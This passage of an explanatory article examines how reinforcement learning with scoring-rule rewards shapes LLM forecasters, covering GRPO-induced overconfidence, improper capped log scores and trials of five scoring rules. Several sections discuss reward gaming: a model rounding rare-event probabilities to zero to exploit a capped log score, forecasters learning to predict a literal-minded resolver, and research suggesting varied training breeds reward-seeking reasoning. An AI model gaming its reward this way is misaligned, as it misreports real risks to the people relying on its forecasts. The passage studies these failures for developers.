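A developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem. On the gene experiments, standard GRPO put the probability on the correct side of 50% in 67% of cases, compared with 68% without the division. On the invented questions, both versions scored 75%. Pushing a 70% forecast to 99% doesn't affect accuracy, because the forecast stays on the same side of 50%, but when forecasts are all pushed toward the extremes, a reader can no longer distinguish a 55% event from a 95% one.

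The gene result somewhat overstates the overconfidence a careful developer would see. GRPO's reward on held-out validation questions started falling early, but the researchers kept training to see where the forecasts would end up. Stopping at the best validation score would have produced a less overconfident model, though also one with less training.

Ye and colleagues ran the same comparison on a forecasting agent that searches the news. They trained GLM-4.5-Air with and without the division, once with the Brier score as the reward and once with the log score, and kept everything else the same. After 39 training steps, they tested each version on 3,188 forecasts. These are the multi-option Brier scores, where lower is better:

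| Reward used in training | With the division | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.763 | 0.673 |
| Log score | 0.779 | 0.687 |

The untrained model scored 0.731, so training with the division made the forecasts worse. Giving every option the same probability would have scored 0.771.

Part of the difference in the first row comes from answers that the scoring program couldn't read, which count as the worst possible forecast. There were 121 of these with the division and 3 without. Leaving them out shrinks the difference from 0.09 to about 0.04. In the second row, the numbers of unreadable answers were almost equal (10 and 13), so nearly all of the difference comes from the probabilities.

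On the readable answers, the top choice was correct about equally often with and without the division. With the division, the forecasts became too extreme, as in Bereket and Leskovec's experiments. The matching result matters because the proof doesn't fully describe a searching agent. It assumes that all the forecasts in a group rest on the same evidence, but the agent finds different articles on each attempt.

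Many developers of forecasting models have already dropped the division, including Turtel and colleagues in 2025 and Chandak and colleagues for OpenForecaster. The main danger now is that someone trains a forecaster with the default settings of a tool meant for math problems.

### Training on single outcomes can damage the reasoning

Removing the division still leaves the problem that each event happens only once. *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting* (Singh, Reddy and Chopra, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to estimate a team's chance of winning during an American football game. Training with rewards based on actual outcomes corrupted the model's written reasoning, and its forecasts no longer followed from that reasoning.

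This is probably because the update treats the whole answer as one unit. If a team with a 70% chance of winning loses, the update favors whatever reasoning led to low forecasts, even if that reasoning was bad. These errors average out over enough games, but a training run is finite, and a paragraph of reasoning can go wrong in far more ways than a single number can.

Singh and colleagues made two changes. They replaced the outcome with the share of past games that teams had won from a similar position. This removes most of the noise. For a 70% event, a single outcome has a standard deviation of 0.46, while the win rate over 100 similar games would have one of about 0.05. They also stopped the reward from changing the reasoning, either by having the model answer directly or by applying the update only to the final forecast. (Damani and colleagues used a similar separation to keep the confidence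 reward from affecting answers.)

The model that answered directly became as well calibrated as the betting market, and better calibrated than a leading general-purpose model with no special training. But it had the same Brier score as the general-purpose model and a simple table of past results, and it had essentially learned what was in the table.

Rewarding a model for matching the past win rate in similar situations works only for questions with many close precedents. Football has thousands of comparable situations, but the possible fall of a particular government has few or none. The reward also gives the model no incentive to use evidence that the past rate leaves out, such as an injury to a key player.

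Training on single outcomes can still improve forecasts, as Ye and colleagues found when they rewarded their agent this way and let the updates change its reasoning. But they measured the forecasts, and the explanation printed above a forecast can become less reliable even as the forecast improves. The football result should therefore worry someone who checks a model's reasoning before trusting its number more than it worries someone who uses only the number.

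### Capping the log score

The way a developer caps the log score determines whether it stays proper.

Ye and colleagues apply their floor of 0.1% only to the probability that the model assigned to the actual outcome, and they prove that this makes the score improper. Suppose an event has a 0.05% chance of happening. If it happens, forecasts of 0.05% and 0% get the same capped penalty. If it doesn't, the 0% forecast gets a perfect score and the 0.05% forecast falls slightly short. Forecasting 0% therefore never scores worse than forecasting the true probability, and usually scores better.

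The incentive to report 0% also applies to some events with chances above the cap. For an event with a 0.2% chance, the honest forecast scores 0.69 points higher than a 0% forecast if the event happens. But the event is so rare that 0% still has the better expected score. The two forecasts have equal expected scores when the chance is about 0.27%, and below that the best forecast is 0%.

In their August 2026 comparison of scoring rules, Turtel and colleagues instead limit the forecast itself to between 0.1% and 99.9% before scoring it. A forecast of 0% then counts as 0.1% whether or not the event happens, so it never gets a perfect score. The rule stays proper because an honest forecaster can't do better by reporting something else, but it is no longer strictly proper, since all forecasts below 0.1% get the same score.

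Exploiting Ye and colleagues' capped score gains a model at most 0.001 points per forecast, too little to noticeably affect its average. The exploit could still matter to someone who asks about rare disasters, such as Sempere's example of the Three Gorges Dam failing. A 0.2% chance of failure is a reason to inspect a dam, but under this cap a model would score best by reporting zero. No experiment has tested whether models trained with a cap learn to round rare events down to zero. The cap doesn't affect Ye and colleagues' main results, which come from training on the Brier score, which needs no cap.

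### Five proper rules, five different forecasters

In theory, every strictly proper scoring rule rewards the same report. To test whether the choice of rule matters in practice, Turtel and colleagues trained five copies of GPT-OSS-120B on news questions, without GRPO's division, and varied only the rule.

The rules differ in how heavily they penalize small errors at each probability. The Brier score penalizes an error of one percentage point equally everywhere, while the log score penalizes it more near 0% and 100%. Two rules from a family called beta scores concentrate the penalty in one region, with Beta(2,8) concentrating it at low probabilities and Beta(8,8) around 50%. The spherical score's penalty varies fairly smoothly over the whole range.

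The table below shows results on 965 later questions, with five forecasts for each. Lower is better in the first two numeric columns. The last column gives the average answer length in tokens (words or pieces of words).

| Reward | Brier score | Calibration error | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.186 | 0.110 | 663 |
| Log | 0.165 | 0.043 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 1,089 |
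| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 2,692 |

All five rules improved the forecasts, but the model trained with Beta(8,8) was hardly better calibrated than the untrained one. This is probably because Beta(8,8) penalizes a small error at 10% about 1,300 times less than the same error at 50%, so it barely rewarded the model for distinguishing 5% from 15%. Only 27% of the training questions resolved to yes, so many of the right forecasts were in the range where this rule barely penalizes errors. The advantage of reporting honestly in that range was probably too small for the model to learn in 200 training steps.

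The differences among the other four rules may be luck. Each model in the table comes from a single training run, and the result depends partly on the seed, a number that fixes the run's random choices. When Turtel and colleagues trained the log and Brier versions with three seeds each, the log version's calibration error ranged from 0.031 to 0.063, which covers the calibration errors of all four better models in the table. Training on the Brier score didn't produce a better average Brier score (0.166) than training on the log score (0.165).

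One difference held up across the three seeds. A statistical model that separates kinds of forecasting error found that the Brier-trained forecasters drew more useful information from the evidence, while the log-trained ones had less random variation and less systematic bias. These strengths roughly offset each other, and both versions were equally good on average at ranking events that happened above events that didn't. Averaging many forecasts reduces random variation, so a developer who plans to do that might prefer the Brier version.

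The five models also wrote answers of very different lengths, so they used different amounts of computing. The Beta(8,8) model wrote about seven times as much as the spherical one and forecast worse.

### Errors, exploits and the traits that spread in training

GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards makes models overconfident, but this isn't an exploit of the scoring rule. An exploit raises the score without making the forecast more useful, whereas this overconfidence lowers the score, even under the rule the developer chose as the reward. For an event with a 70% chance of happening, a forecast of 70% gets the best expected Brier score, but GRPO's updates would push the model away from that forecast.

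This makes the error easier to catch than most of the other failures, because a developer who tracks the score on fresh questions will see it get worse. With the insulin pump question, by contrast, a forecaster that learns to predict how a literal-minded resolver will rule gets a better score, so nothing looks wrong.

The training algorithm still makes whatever earns an above-average advantage more common. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for quantifying the training pressures that make a model's traits more or less common.

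*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies a related idea from evolutionary biology, the Price equation. In biology, a trait spreads if the individuals that have it leave more offspring than average. In training, the individuals are the model's possible outputs, and an output's advantage takes the place of its number of offspring. In a small simulation with GRPO, traits correlated with high reward became more common and those correlated with low reward became rarer, and the equation closely matched these changes.

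In the table of four forecasts, overconfidence (forecasting 90% when the true probability is 70%) has an average advantage of −0.0175 without the division and +0.46 with it. Training therefore makes overconfidence less common without the division and more common with it, even though the questions and scoring rule are the same. Other habits could spread along with overconfidence, because the update also covers the reasoning. If extreme forecasts tend to follow paragraphs that dismiss contrary evidence, such paragraphs should also become more common, though nobody has measured this in a forecasting model.

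The other two cases where training departs from the theorem are less serious. A model that rounds the probabilities of rare events down to zero under a capped log score would exploit the rule, because its score would improve, but only by a thousandth of a point. The weak calibration under Beta(8,8) is a failure to learn, since a better-calibrated model would have scored higher.

A model can deliberately exploit a scoring rule only if it reasons about what its training rewards. *Physics of RL* uses a simplified mathematical model to study when training favors such reasoning over habits that happen to score well. It suggests that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, even if the trained model rarely reasons that way at first. One explanation is that working out what the grader rewards helps on every task, while a habit helps only on the tasks it fits. No one has tested this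 hypothesis on forecasters. If it holds for them, a model trained only on yes-or-no news questions is more likely to pick up narrow habits, and a general-purpose agent that also learns to forecast is more likely to look for loopholes.

Developers can check for errors like GRPO's division by training on questions with known probabilities before they train on real events. Bereket and Leskovec's first experiment used only 20 categories of this kind and a table of numbers as the model. These questions are never annulled or ambiguously worded, and the model can't influence their outcomes. If the forecasts drift from the known probabilities, the fault therefore lies in the reward or the training algorithm.
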